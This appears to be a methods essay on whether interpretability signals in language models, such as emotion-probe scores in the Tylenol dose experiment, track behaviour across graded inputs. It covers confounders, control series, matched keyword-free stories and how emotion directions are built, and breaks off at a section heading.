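# Testing whether a model's internal signals track behaviour across graded inputs

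## What the test asks and how a model's internals are measured

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network as it turns input text into output text. They often claim that a signal, meaning a number computed from the model's internals, represents a property such as danger, fear or confidence. A graded test checks such a claim by increasing the property in the input text in steps, keeping the rest of the text as constant as possible, and recording whether the signal and the model's behaviour change with it.

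In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, messages in which a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) they have just taken for back pain. The researchers varied the dose from safe to dangerous. As the dose rose, an internal score that they had labelled "afraid" rose and one labelled "calm" fell.

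It is tempting to conclude that the model registers the danger and that this shapes its reply. Those are two claims, and the rising score bears only on the claim about registering danger. (Whether anything is felt is another matter again. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, disclaims any conclusion about that.)

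### From a message to a score

Before a language model processes a message, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, then a small network transforms the result. Both steps add their output to the token's list. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and they call its values at a given token and layer the activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. One of these tokens is added to the text, and the computation repeats for the next one.

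Each score describes the model's state at one layer and one token, since that state has no single location. Sofroniew and colleagues took their scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins. By that point, attention can already have carried forward information about the dose from earlier in the message.

A model's activation is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Most signals rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the concept is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that people use this assumption for two separate purposes, measuring a concept and changing it, and that it holds for some concepts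 but not others. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single line can capture. How the concept is defined also matters. In one network trained on the board game Othello, linear methods correctly identified discs as black or white only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but reached 99 percent when researchers recast the question as "my disc or yours". For this reason, Lee and colleagues hold that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a stated model, location, concept and dataset.

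A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along a direction. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score = activation · direction = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃

In an invented example, the direction for "afraid" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a message about 500 mg produces the activation (1, 2, 0). The score is 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A message about 16,000 mg produces (2, 2, 3), and its score is 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. A real probe computes the same kind of sum over thousands of entries, sometimes with a constant added.

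The sum loses much of the information in the activation. This probe ignores the middle entry, and the activation (6, 9, 0) would also score 3.6, although it is very different from (2, 2, 3). If the first entry responds to danger and the third to large numbers, the score will rise with either, and we can't tell from the score alone which one raised it.

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the same direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observes what the model writes. Adding twice the direction to the 500 mg activation gives (2.2, 2, 1.6) and raises the score by exactly 2, to 2.6, because the direction has length 1. This increase follows from the arithmetic, so the finding would be a change in the model's reply, not the higher score.

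### Three links that are easy to run together

The painkiller case has an input (the dose), a signal (the "afraid" score) and a behaviour (say, whether the reply urges the user to call for medical help). The input is linked to the signal if raising the dose raises the score, and to the behaviour if raising the dose changes the reply. A researcher can check the link from input to behaviour without examining the model's internals. The link from signal to behaviour is harder to check, because the researcher has to find out whether the reply would change if the score changed and the message stayed the same.

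Brain imaging has had the same problem for longer, with a stimulus, a pattern of brain activity and a response in place of the dose, the score and the reply. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things vary together, one causes the other or they share a cause. When an experimenter assigns stimuli at random, the brain activity cannot have caused the stimulus and nothing else can have caused both, so if the activity varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must affect the activity. This argument doesn't apply to activity and response, because the experimenter assigned neither, so activity that varies with the response is, in the paper's wording, "only potentially a cause".

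Their rules support firmer conclusions about what is not a cause. If activity and response are independent, the activity does not cause the response, provided that no two effects cancel exactly. A flat signal can therefore refute the claim that it causes the behaviour, but a rising signal is not enough to confirm that claim.

The dose can change both the score and the reply even when the score has no effect on the reply. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to show how by inspection. The network adds three numbers. A probe perfectly recovers the sum of the first two from one internal unit, but that unit has zero weight in the output, so the network computes its answer another way.

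In a graded series on this model, the inputs start at 1, 2 and 3, the unit holds 3 and the answer is 6. Raising the first input to 2 and then to 3 moves the unit to 4 and then 5, and the answer to 7 and then 8, so the signal and the behaviour rise by the same amount each time. Overwriting the unit with 100 does not change the answer, which stays at 8.

Real language models also seem to contain something like a dead unit, a signal that can be read from the model but doesn't affect its output, though in a messier form. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and examined an existing probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many component features, and deleted features in groups of equal size. Deleting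 16 features that both weighed heavily in the probe and strongly influenced the model's answer flipped 13 percent of the answers (27 percent with a larger group of 54). Deleting features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 6 percent, even though it disturbed the probe's score more. Deleting random features flipped 1 percent.

The gap shrinks to about 12 percent against 8.5 on statements that were not used to choose the features, and the result comes from one probe in one model. Tiwari and colleagues also chose a probe whose direction as a whole does influence answers. The moderate reading is probably right, that a direction can mix parts the model relies on with parts that only occur alongside them.

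Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Activations have so many entries that some will correlate with almost any property by chance. They suggest using probes only to generate hypotheses, and interventions to confirm them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point and add that later layers may never use the property a probe finds.

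A signal that merely correlates with a behaviour can still be useful for detecting it. Sharkey and colleagues allow that such a signal can be acceptable as long as the correlation holds in the situations where people will rely on it. But the signal may not cause the behaviour, so reducing it may not change what the model does.

### What several levels add

Many probe studies compare two conditions, such as frightening and neutral texts. A signal unrelated to fear has an even chance of differing between them in the expected direction. Six graded levels can be ordered in 720 ways, so an unrelated signal whose scores fall in random order has a 1 in 720 chance of rising at every step.

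Testing several levels also shows the shape of the curve. The usual daily limit of paracetamol for a healthy adult is 4,000 mg, so the danger hardly changes between 200 and 600 mg but changes a great deal between 4,000 and 12,000 mg. A signal that tracks danger should therefore stay nearly flat at low doses and then rise, while a signal that tracks only the size of the number would not be expected to bend at the medical limit. Comparing one low dose with one high dose cannot distinguish the two, because both signals are higher at the high dose.

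The test also compares the doses at which the replies and the score change. Suppose the replies switch from ordinary advice to emergency warnings at 5,000 mg, but the "afraid" score does not change until 10,000 mg. The score can hardly be what produces the warnings at 5,000 mg. If both change at the same dose, the hypothesis gains some support, but many rival hypotheses would also fit that result.

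Adding levels cannot remove a confounder, a third factor that moves the signal and behaviour together. Random assignment does not help here either, because the number on the page rises with every step up in danger. A signal that tracks the size of the number would pass the one-in-720 test as easily as one that tracks danger. Extra levels do rule out some confounders, since any that remain must rise in the same order, with roughly the same shape and the same threshold. Ruling out the rest requires other inputs, such as a series in which the number grows but the danger does not.

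### Four ways to get the same curve

Suppose the "afraid" score and the share of replies that urge medical help both rise with the dose. At least four different causal relationships would produce this pattern.

**The signal drives the behaviour.** The causal order is dose → signal → reply. The dangerous dose raises the score, and later layers use whatever the score measures to compose the warning. This is what people usually mean when they say a model "acts on" an internal state. It can be tested by raising the score by hand on a harmless message, which should produce warnings that the message does not call for. Sofroniew and colleagues report steering effects of roughly this kind in other tasks.

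**Signal and behaviour follow the input separately.** The dose affects both the signal and the reply, but the signal does not affect the reply (signal ← dose → reply). The score may measure danger well while another part of the network produces the warning, as in Geiger's adding machine. Raising or lowering the score would then not change the reply.

In principle, researchers can distinguish these two arrangements from the data even without steering. If the signal carries the whole effect, the dose should not help predict the reply among messages with the same score. If the paths are separate, the score should not help predict the reply among messages with the same dose. Researchers need several differently worded messages at each dose to make this comparison, because a model's activation is completely determined by the text before it, and a single message would give only one score per dose.

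**The score and the reply both follow a confounder.** Something that often accompanies danger, such as large numbers or emergency vocabulary, changes both, while danger itself changes neither. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, shows that vocabulary alone can distinguish emotions in stories. He replaced the language model with fixed word vectors, which record the words each word tends to appear near in a large body of text, and averaged them over each story, ignoring word order. The stories covered twelve emotions and were written to avoid naming them. Given a story about one emotion and a story about another, the averages ranked the right story higher 84 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

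Barenholtz used newly generated stories because the originals from the emotion study are not public, and he says his comparison does not address the study's steering results. His objection also applies less to the painkiller messages than to whole stories, since only the number changes between messages. But "16,000 mg" may itself tend to appear near mentions of overdoses in the training text.

A model's behaviour feeds back into its internal signals, because the model writes one token at a time and everything it has written becomes input for the next token. Once a reply contains the words "call an ambulance", a score taken later in that reply may be high because of those words. If so, the dose affects the reply and the reply affects the signal, and a researcher who averages the score over the whole reply will find a strong correlation that comes from the behaviour influencing the signal.

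Weichwald and colleagues deal with the equivalent loop in brain experiments by giving each variable a time, so that a response at one moment can count as a stimulus at the next. For language models, researchers can take the score before the reply starts, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. This works fully only for the first reply in a conversation, because the input for later replies includes the model's earlier answers. A score taken before a later reply can still reflect alarm that the model expressed two turns ago.

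## Writing inputs that differ in one respect

The simplest graded series repeats one sentence with a larger number each time, as in the Tylenol messages. Researchers need more than one such series to tell whether the model is responding to the size of the number or to its meaning.

### Prompts in which only a number changes

Sofroniew and colleagues had already shown that their emotion scores respond to whole messages. The "sad" score, for example, responds to the death of a dog, and the "afraid" score to a break-in. But those messages differ in almost every word, so a score could be responding to the phrase "passed away" rather than to a loss. To rule this out, they wrote templates in which only a number changes, including the Tylenol message. Hong (2026) rebuilt the experiment on another model in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* and counts six templates in the original, including one about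 hours without food, each with plotted scores for afraid, happy, sad and calm.

The plotted scores are cosines. A cosine is the probe's usual sum divided by the lengths of both lists, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Hong puts the original values between about −0.08 and 0.08. These values are stronger than they look, because in a space with thousands of dimensions two unrelated directions have a cosine very close to zero.

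Sofroniew and colleagues conclude from these curves that the emotion directions "track semantic interpretation of the prompt rather than surface-level lexical or numerical patterns". The claim about lexical patterns is well supported, since the words don't change. But a rising curve isn't enough to rule out numerical patterns, because in the Tylenol template the number rises with the danger.

The "calm" score falls as the "afraid" score rises, but this is weaker evidence than a separate experiment would provide. If the calm direction were the exact opposite of the afraid direction, the calm score would equal the afraid score with its sign reversed, and would fall whenever the afraid score rose, whatever the cause. Real emotion directions are not exact opposites, but Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotions of opposite tone generally have negative cosines with each other.

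A follow-up test gives better evidence. The user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, has no pain left and asks for help getting more. Only one digit differs, and the cheerful wording would lower a fear score if it had any effect. At the token for that digit, the early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" score. The difference grows in later layers and is largest at the colon before the reply. A score that responded only to the digit 8 should have differed early, at the digit itself. The score could still be responding to the size of the whole quantity, which the model can work out only after combining the digit with the zeros and the unit. Two doses also can't show where the slope of the score changes as the dose increases.

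The follow-up template also keeps the number of characters in the prompt constant, because its numbers go from 1,000 to 8,000. Going from 800 to 16,000 adds two digits and may add a token. The prompt then gets longer as the danger increases, and a signal that changes with length would look like one that tracks danger.

### Twenty-four trends on a smaller model

Hong ran the six templates on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with emotion directions built the same way. In the Tylenol template, the dose ranged from 500 to 8,000 mg. Six templates and four emotions give 24 trends, and Hong summarised each with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. Of these trends, 19 had the expected sign and 20 had a rank correlation above 0.7 in absolute value.

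Hong counts both results as passes, but Hong also set the pass marks (17 and 12). If each sign were a fair coin flip, 17 or more would come out right about 3 percent of the time, and 19 or more about 0.3 percent. But the trends are not independent, because all four scores in a template come from the same activations and some of the directions oppose each other. If the four always succeeded or failed together, a pass would require five of the six templates, which would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. The real figure lies somewhere between these cases, so the result is encouraging but not strong.

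Five trends had the wrong sign but only four were weak, so at least one of the wrong-sign trends was strong, and possibly all five were. In those cases the score moved steadily with the number, in a direction that the intended emotion doesn't explain. Perhaps the score was tracking the size of the number, or perhaps the expected direction was doubtful. For instance, it isn't obvious how the "sad" score should change as someone takes more Tylenol.

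The criterion of 0.7 ignores the sign, so it can't rule out a signal that tracks only the size of the number. Such a signal would pass on every template. The sign test is more useful, but how much more depends on the mix of templates. If a larger number were bad news in most of them, a signal that tracked only the number's size could have most of the expected signs for "afraid" by accident.

The vertical axis in the report is labelled "cosine similarity" but runs from −1.5 to 2.0, while a cosine must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the wide range to larger activations in Llama, but cosine similarity doesn't depend on activation size. The plotted values are probably ordinary probe scores, which could rank differently from the cosines if activation size changed with the dose.

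### The same numbers without the danger

A control series is a graded series that shares a suspected confounder but lacks the property of interest. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used one to test for an effect of number size. They had built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as compassion and cruelty, in the open models Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In an appendix, they repeated the Tylenol experiment with the cheerful message, in nine steps from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, and measured each direction's cosine at the last token before the reply.

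The control series changes the message so that the user has walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps, feels great, has no pain left and would like help doing more. The numerals and most of the wording are the same in both series, so anything that responds to "9,000" itself should respond in both.

The messages about two other drugs are less closely matched. The cough syrup message has the same cheerful wording, but its doses run from 100 to 900 ml. An ordinary dose is a few spoonfuls, so every level is an overdose. The ibuprofen message is a plain statement about back pain, with 14 unevenly spaced doses from 100 to 19,200 mg. It differs from the step message in wording, spacing and number of digits, and any of these could cause a difference between the two curves.

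Scherbakov and colleagues report that responses along the directions they display rise with the drug amounts in all three models. They also report that responses to step counts stay near zero, as do responses along a random direction. They describe this as reproducing the Tylenol result.

The problem is how they chose the directions to display. For each of the 1,036 directions, they measured the change in cosine from the lowest to the highest amount of each drug, averaged the three changes and subtracted the change for steps. They then plotted the two directions with the highest values for each model. The plot could therefore include only directions that rose with the drugs and rose less with the steps, and it shows this pattern on the same prompts they used to select the directions.

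If none of the 1,036 directions had anything to do with medicine or danger, and their values on this measure followed a bell curve centred on zero, the best two would still lie about three standard deviations above zero. Many of the directions overlap, so the effective number of tries is smaller than 1,036, but it is still far more than two. The comparison uses only one random direction; a fair one would draw 1,036 and display the best two by the same rule. Even that might be too lenient. In another appendix, Scherbakov and colleagues find that activations in Qwen3-8B vary more along concept directions than along random ones, so values along concept directions can be expected to change more when almost anything in a prompt changes.

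The curves show that some directions in the collection respond differently to Tylenol and to steps, but this is a weak claim. The model's activations will certainly change differently for 9,000 mg of a drug than for 9,000 steps, and with so many directions, one or two are likely to reflect the difference.

The levels between the two ends are more informative, because the selection rule did not use them. If the Tylenol curve stayed flat up to the daily limit of about 4,000 mg and then climbed, that would be evidence of a response to danger, even if that rule selected the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues claim only that the scores rise.

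A stricter version would take almost no extra work. The researchers could choose the directions using the Tylenol and steps inputs, then report results for those directions on the cough syrup inputs and a reworded control. Or they could fix one direction before looking at any results, such as the calm–fear pair in their collection, and report its curve regardless of its shape.

### Four series for one property

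A step count is one of several useful controls. A fuller design tests the same signal on series that separate danger from number size in different ways. The messages below are invented examples in which the property is danger to the user.

| How danger depends on the number | Message | Values | A danger signal should | A number-size signal should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is worse | "I have taken {x} mg of Tylenol today." | 1,000 to 9,000 | stay low to about 4,000, then rise | rise throughout |
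| More is better | "I am stranded in the desert today with {x} ml of water." | 1,000 to 9,000 | fall, then level off | rise throughout |
| Both extremes are bad | "My body temperature today is {x} °C." | 33 to 42 | fall to about 37, then rise | rise throughout |
| The number is irrelevant | "I have taken 500 mg of Tylenol today. My receipt number is {x}." | 1,000 to 9,000 | stay flat | rise throughout |

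If the signal tracked only number size, it would give four rising lines, though the one for temperature would be very shallow because the values span just nine units. Tracking only danger would give four different shapes. The signal may well respond to both, in which case we can use the series to estimate how much each contributes.

Suppose the score rises by 5 over the Tylenol series and falls by 1 over the water series. If danger changes by the same amount D in both, in opposite directions, and number size adds the same amount N to each, then

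D + N = 5 and −D + N = −1

so N = 2 and D = 3. The receipt series provides a check, since its score should rise by about 2. If it rises by 4 instead, then something in this simple account is wrong. Perhaps the two effects do not add up, or perhaps a litre of water in the desert is not as dangerous as 9,000 mg of Tylenol.

A signal is least likely to pass the temperature series by accident, because few confounders fall and then rise around 37 °C. The researcher should compare the signal with danger rather than with temperature. If a signal reads 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 at the nine whole degrees from 33 to 41 °C, its correlation with temperature is zero, even though it would track danger perfectly if danger grew evenly on both sides of 37 °C. In reality, danger doesn't grow evenly. A reading of 35 °C is already the threshold of hypothermia, while 39 °C is a fever that many people treat at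 home. So the researcher needs a danger rating for each message, from doctors or published medical thresholds, and should set these ratings before looking at the signal.

The receipt series is more useful if half the messages mention 500 mg and the other half 9,000 mg. A danger signal should then give two flat lines as the irrelevant number changes, with the 9,000 mg line well above the other. With only one dose, a flat line could just mean that the signal doesn't respond to anything in the message.

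Passing all four series would not rule out every other explanation of the signal. A signal for bad news in general would also pass them, but it would probably respond to a parking fine that grows from 20 to 900 dollars too, which is unpleasant but not dangerous. A signal for unusual statements would do well on the Tylenol and temperature series, because people rarely write about taking 9,000 mg or having a temperature of 42 °C. The water series counts against this second explanation, since a single litre is an ordinary amount to mention. A series about an absurd but harmless number of knitted scarves would test it directly.

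A flat curve can reflect missing knowledge rather than a bad probe. If a small model has never learned the limit for Tylenol, we wouldn't expect its danger signal to bend at 4,000 mg. Asking the model separately whether each dose is safe would distinguish the two explanations.

Each series also needs several wordings. Testing nine doses in one sentence gives nine data points, but all nine share whatever is odd about that sentence. Ten templates with five levels each give much stronger evidence for a claim about danger in general than one template with fifty levels.

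### Stories with the emotion taken out

Researchers can vary a property by changing a number in the text only if the property comes in amounts. For a property like betrayal, they have to change the story itself, and with it the words. The usual remedy is to write a matched pair of texts that are alike in length, setting and structure, only one of which has the property.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short English texts for this purpose. Keeman criticises earlier material for naming the emotion it is meant to test. If a probe responds to "I am furious", it may be detecting anger or just the word "furious".

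The core of the set is 192 third-person stories, each evoking one of eight emotions from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion appears in six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal or medical failure, with four stories for each combination. Using six situations makes it easier to notice when a signal responds to money trouble rather than rage.

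No story may contain the name of its emotion, a close synonym, a related form such as "furiously", or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Keeman, a clinical psychologist, designed the set and wrote the stories to follow this rule. He checked them against lists of emotion words and with a program that scores the tone of individual words, then rewrote any wording these checks flagged.

Each of the 192 stories has a neutral partner. In one of the rage stories, a man sits at a table looking at the statement for his daughter's college fund, which shows a balance of zero. His brother has signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just under the amount that would trigger a report. In the week of the last withdrawal, his brother sat at the same table and urged him to save more for her. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral partner, the same man looks at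 the same kind of statement, which shows that the fund has grown by four percent and received six automatic deposits over nine months. He picks up his phone to check the account online. The texts are 82 and 81 words long.

The two stories are well matched by the standards of the field, but they differ in more than one respect. The rage story has thrown papers, withdrawals and a zero balance, while the neutral one has sorted papers, deposits and growth. Keeman fairly claims that a signal which separates the two cannot be relying on emotion keywords. But the signal might be tracking "withdrawal", so he goes too far in suggesting that, in principle, it must be tracking the emotion.

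One of two smaller groups of texts consists of 48 moderate stories. They cover the same eight emotions in three of the six situations, with lower stakes and two stories for each combination. These stories allow a graded test. A signal that tracks how much emotion there is should be lower for a moderate story than for an intense one, while a signal that tracks only which emotion is present should be about the same for both. Keeman supplies the texts for this test but does not run it.

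Anyone who does run the test will have only three levels: neutral, moderate and intense. An unrelated signal has a 1 in 6 chance of putting three levels in the right order, so that order has to recur across the 24 combinations of emotion and situation to count as evidence. The moderate stories have no neutral partners of their own. Keeman also lowered the intensity in several ways, by making events less severe, more ambiguous or more distant in time. A signal that tracks certainty could therefore be lower for an ambiguous story than for an intense one, even if it had nothing to do with rage.

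The remaining 48 texts are vivid but emotionless, describing for example a lathe cutting brass or a ship in coastal waters. They are as long and as detailed as the emotional stories, so if a probe scores both highly, it is probably responding to rich description. However, these texts contain no relationships between people, so they can't rule out a signal for family matters. To do that, a researcher also needs the neutral partners, which keep the father, the daughter and the brother.

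### What Keeman's checks found

Keeman ran the texts through three programs and, for comparison, did the same with 90 texts from an existing collection that do contain emotion words.

VADER, a program that adds up positive and negative values for individual words, gave the emotional stories clearly different scores from their neutral partners. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a billion. Keeman found that the strongly positive or negative words behind the scores described events and circumstances, such as "wrong", "death" and "died", and that none of them named an emotion. He also points out that VADER got the tone backwards for most emotions, scoring amazement as negative and rage as slightly positive.

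That is a reasonable defence of the keyword ban, but it is also direct evidence that the words differ systematically between the two halves of the pairs. A probe can separate the halves using any words that appear more often in one than in the other, whether or not VADER scores those words as positive.

A check with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 words to emotions, was more reassuring. Emotion-linked words made up 6.0 percent of the emotional stories and 7.1 percent of the neutral ones.

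The last program was a neural classifier trained on comments from Reddit. It gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.29 for the moderate ones and 0.24 for the neutral ones. The order is right, although the moderate stories sit only about a quarter of the way from neutral to intense. (They also cover just three of the situations, so a proper comparison would restrict the other stories to the same three.)

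The classifier named the intended emotion in only 5.2 percent of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5 percent of the texts containing emotion words. Random guessing among its seven categories would be right 14.3 percent of the time. It labelled most of the stories as disgust. Keeman takes this as a sign that the emotion cannot be identified from the vocabulary, but some stories may simply not convey the emotion on their label clearly. Ratings from human readers would help to decide between these explanations, but Keeman set the intensity by his own clinical judgement and validated the texts with software.

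He also acknowledges as limitations that one person wrote all the texts and that they are all in English and in the third person. The third person matters to anyone who wants to combine these stories with number templates, in which users normally describe their own situation. He considers loathing the emotion most at risk of leaking through associated language.

Keeman wrongly lists the stories behind Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion directions among materials that name the emotion. The researchers told the model in their published instructions never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through actions, speech and circumstances. Such an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a word-by-word audit.

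### How much the words give away

Keeman's three programs were not trained on his pairs. VADER and the NRC list assign fixed values to words, and the classifier was trained on Reddit text. A probe is trained on the texts it is meant to separate, so a word counter trained on the same texts is a fairer comparison. Scherbakov and colleagues built one for their stories.

Scherbakov and colleagues also used matched stories. For each pair of concepts, a language model invented a situation and wrote two stories from it, one for each concept, with the same characters and setting. The word counter turns each story into a list of how often it uses each word and two-word phrase, giving less weight to common ones. It averages these lists for each concept and subtracts the second concept's average from the first's. A new story gets a higher score the more its vocabulary resembles that of the first concept's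 stories. Word order affects the score only through the two-word phrases. The researchers used 200 English stories per concept and scored only stories that had not gone into the averages.

The reported result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen story from the first group scores higher than one from the second. If three stories about admitting an error score 5, 4 and 2, and three about hiding one score 3, 1 and 0, the story about admitting an error scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

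Across the 1,036 concept pairs, the median AUROC was 0.986, and 92 percent of pairs scored above 0.90. Removing 107 very common words such as "the" and "to" lowered the median only to 0.984. For the pairs tested with shuffled labels, it dropped to about 0.5, as expected. The wording of the stories explains the high scores. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one.

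Even when two stories share a setting, a cast and a plot, a program that counts words can usually distinguish them. This agrees with Barenholtz's finding that averaged word vectors can distinguish emotions in stories that never name them. A few concepts are harder to distinguish by vocabulary, including egoism versus altruism (0.719) and truthfulness versus lying (0.834). These are better suited to a matched-text test, because a probe that separates them well is doing something the word counter can't.

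The figure also gives a reason to question Keeman's earlier conclusion that models detect emotion without emotion words. Using 96 of these keyword-free stories, he found that probes in six models separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000) from early layers on. But a word counter trained on the same pairs might also score close to 1, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers mostly reflect the tone of individual words regardless of context. The probes may therefore have picked up on individual words, which would explain the result at least as well as Keeman's conclusion does.

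Scherbakov and colleagues used masking to test whether a direction depends on the words that separate the two sides of a concept pair, since separability alone does not prove this. For ten concept pairs, they took the 30 words that best distinguished each side and replaced every occurrence with a generic noun such as "thing" or "place". They then rebuilt the direction in Qwen3-8B from the masked stories and compared it with the original. As a control, they masked 60 other words.

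Eight of the ten rebuilt directions had a cosine between 0.94 and 0.98 with the original. The exceptions were universalism, at 0.91, and a concept labelled "utilitarian push", at 0.78. Masking the control words left the cosine at 0.98 or above in every case. Scherbakov and colleagues take this to suggest the directions capture the concept and not just its characteristic vocabulary.

That seems likely for most of the ten, but the test is weaker than it looks. Even at a cosine of 0.95, the two directions are about 18 degrees apart, and at 0.78 they are about 39 degrees apart. In all ten cases, the telling words mattered more than the control words. In stories of a few hundred words, removing 60 words can also leave many other clues in place, such as "forgive" when "sorry" is removed. Running the word counter again on the masked stories would show how much information was left. If it still reached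 0.95, the vocabulary would be nearly as informative as before, so a nearly unchanged direction would not be surprising.

### Keeping the word and changing the meaning

Keeman removes the emotion word but keeps the emotion. Another approach keeps the word and removes the emotion, which is in some ways more convincing because the word appears in both texts. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user says they are feeling a certain emotion with messages in which the user says they are not. In the early layers, the score at the emotion word was similar for both. By the late layers, it had dropped to near zero in the negated version but stayed high in the other. A signal that only detected the word would have stayed high in both.

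They also changed the context of an identical passage. A user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. Over the shared description, the "happy" score hardly differed between the versions in early layers but did differ in late ones, and the gap was very pronounced at the colon before the reply. The scored tokens are the same in both versions, which weakens the word explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because "hard" and "good" are still in the earlier text and attention can carry their tone forward.

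The same idea can turn Keeman's college-fund story into a proper graded series. The researcher would keep the statement, the zero balance, the six withdrawals and the brother's signature in every version, and change only one sentence about how the money came to be spent:

1. The brother paid the daughter's tuition with it, as the two men had agreed.
2. He paid her tuition with it but forgot to mention it.
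3. He borrowed it without asking and has promised to return it.
4. He spent it on himself and admitted this when asked.
5. He spent it on himself and denied it when asked.

"Withdrawal" and "zero" now appear at every level, so they can't produce the trend, but words such as "agreed" and "denied" still can. With thirty stories built this way, the researcher could train the word counter on twenty and test whether it can put the levels of the other ten in order. If it can't, a probe that can is responding to more than vocabulary. If it can, the stories need rewriting before anyone looks at the model's activations.

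## Reading the signal from the model

A model computes thousands of numbers for every token, but a graded test needs one number per input. Researchers make a series of choices to get that number, and each choice can create or hide a trend. Sofroniew and colleagues published most of their method for computing emotion scores, so it is a convenient example to follow.

### Building a direction from stories

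Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions. For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The topics were the same for every emotion, so a difference between the average fear story and the average joy story is unlikely to come from the topic.

The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If hₜ is the activation at token t and the story has T tokens, the story's average is

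s = (h₅₀ + h₅₁ + … + h_T) / (T − 49)

Averaging s over the 1,200 stories for an emotion e gives a list mₑ. The direction for that emotion is the difference between mₑ and the average over all the emotions:

vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. It also means that the "afraid" direction points from the average emotion towards fear, rather than from unemotional text towards fear.

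The choice of baseline alone can produce a "fear" trend, as an invented example shows. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first responding to drama of any kind and the second to fear. Fear stories average (4, 2), all emotional stories together average (4, 0), and neutral text averages (0, 0). Subtracting the emotional-story average from the fear average gives a fear direction of (0, 2), while subtracting the neutral average gives (4, 2). If a series of messages becomes more dramatic but no more frightening, moving the activation from (1, 0) to (3, 0), the score stays at 0 along the first direction but climbs from 4 to 12 along the second.

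Subtracting the common average makes the 171 directions add up to zero, so their dot products with any activation also add up to zero. (The same is true of cosines if each is weighted by the length of its direction.) If the "afraid" score rises with the dose, at least one other score therefore has to fall. It is still informative that "calm" falls and "terrified" does not.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

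Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes moved their scores. To reduce this, they ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and computed the principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers took enough components, u₁ to u_k, to account for 50 percent of the variance, and removed them from every emotion direction:

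wₑ = vₑ − (vₑ · u₁)u₁ − … − (vₑ · u_k)u_k

If a direction is (3, 4) and the only neutral component is (1, 0), removing that component leaves a cleaned direction of (0, 4). If raising the dose then moves the activation from (1, 1) to (5, 1), the score rises from 7 to 19 with the original direction but stays at 4 with the cleaned one. The cleaning has removed an artefact if the activation's first entry tracks message length, but it has hidden part of a real effect if that entry tracks urgency, which also varies in neutral conversations.

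The neutral texts therefore determine what the cleaning removes. If they are dialogues that seldom mention large numbers, the cleaned signal will still respond to number size. Anyone preparing a dose test could add receipts, step counts and other harmless texts full of numbers to the neutral set.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that their findings broadly hold without the cleaning. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applies the recipe, with newly generated stories, to Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained to predict text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Cleaning removed 18 percent of the variance in the directions. It raised the correlation between the main axis along which the emotions differ and human ratings of pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72. So the overall layout hardly changes, though a single direction's response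 to a dose could still change considerably.

What remains is to score a new message. If h is its activation at the chosen layer and token, and |h| is the length of that list, the cosine is

score = (h · wₑ) / (|h| |wₑ|)

### Choosing the layer and the token

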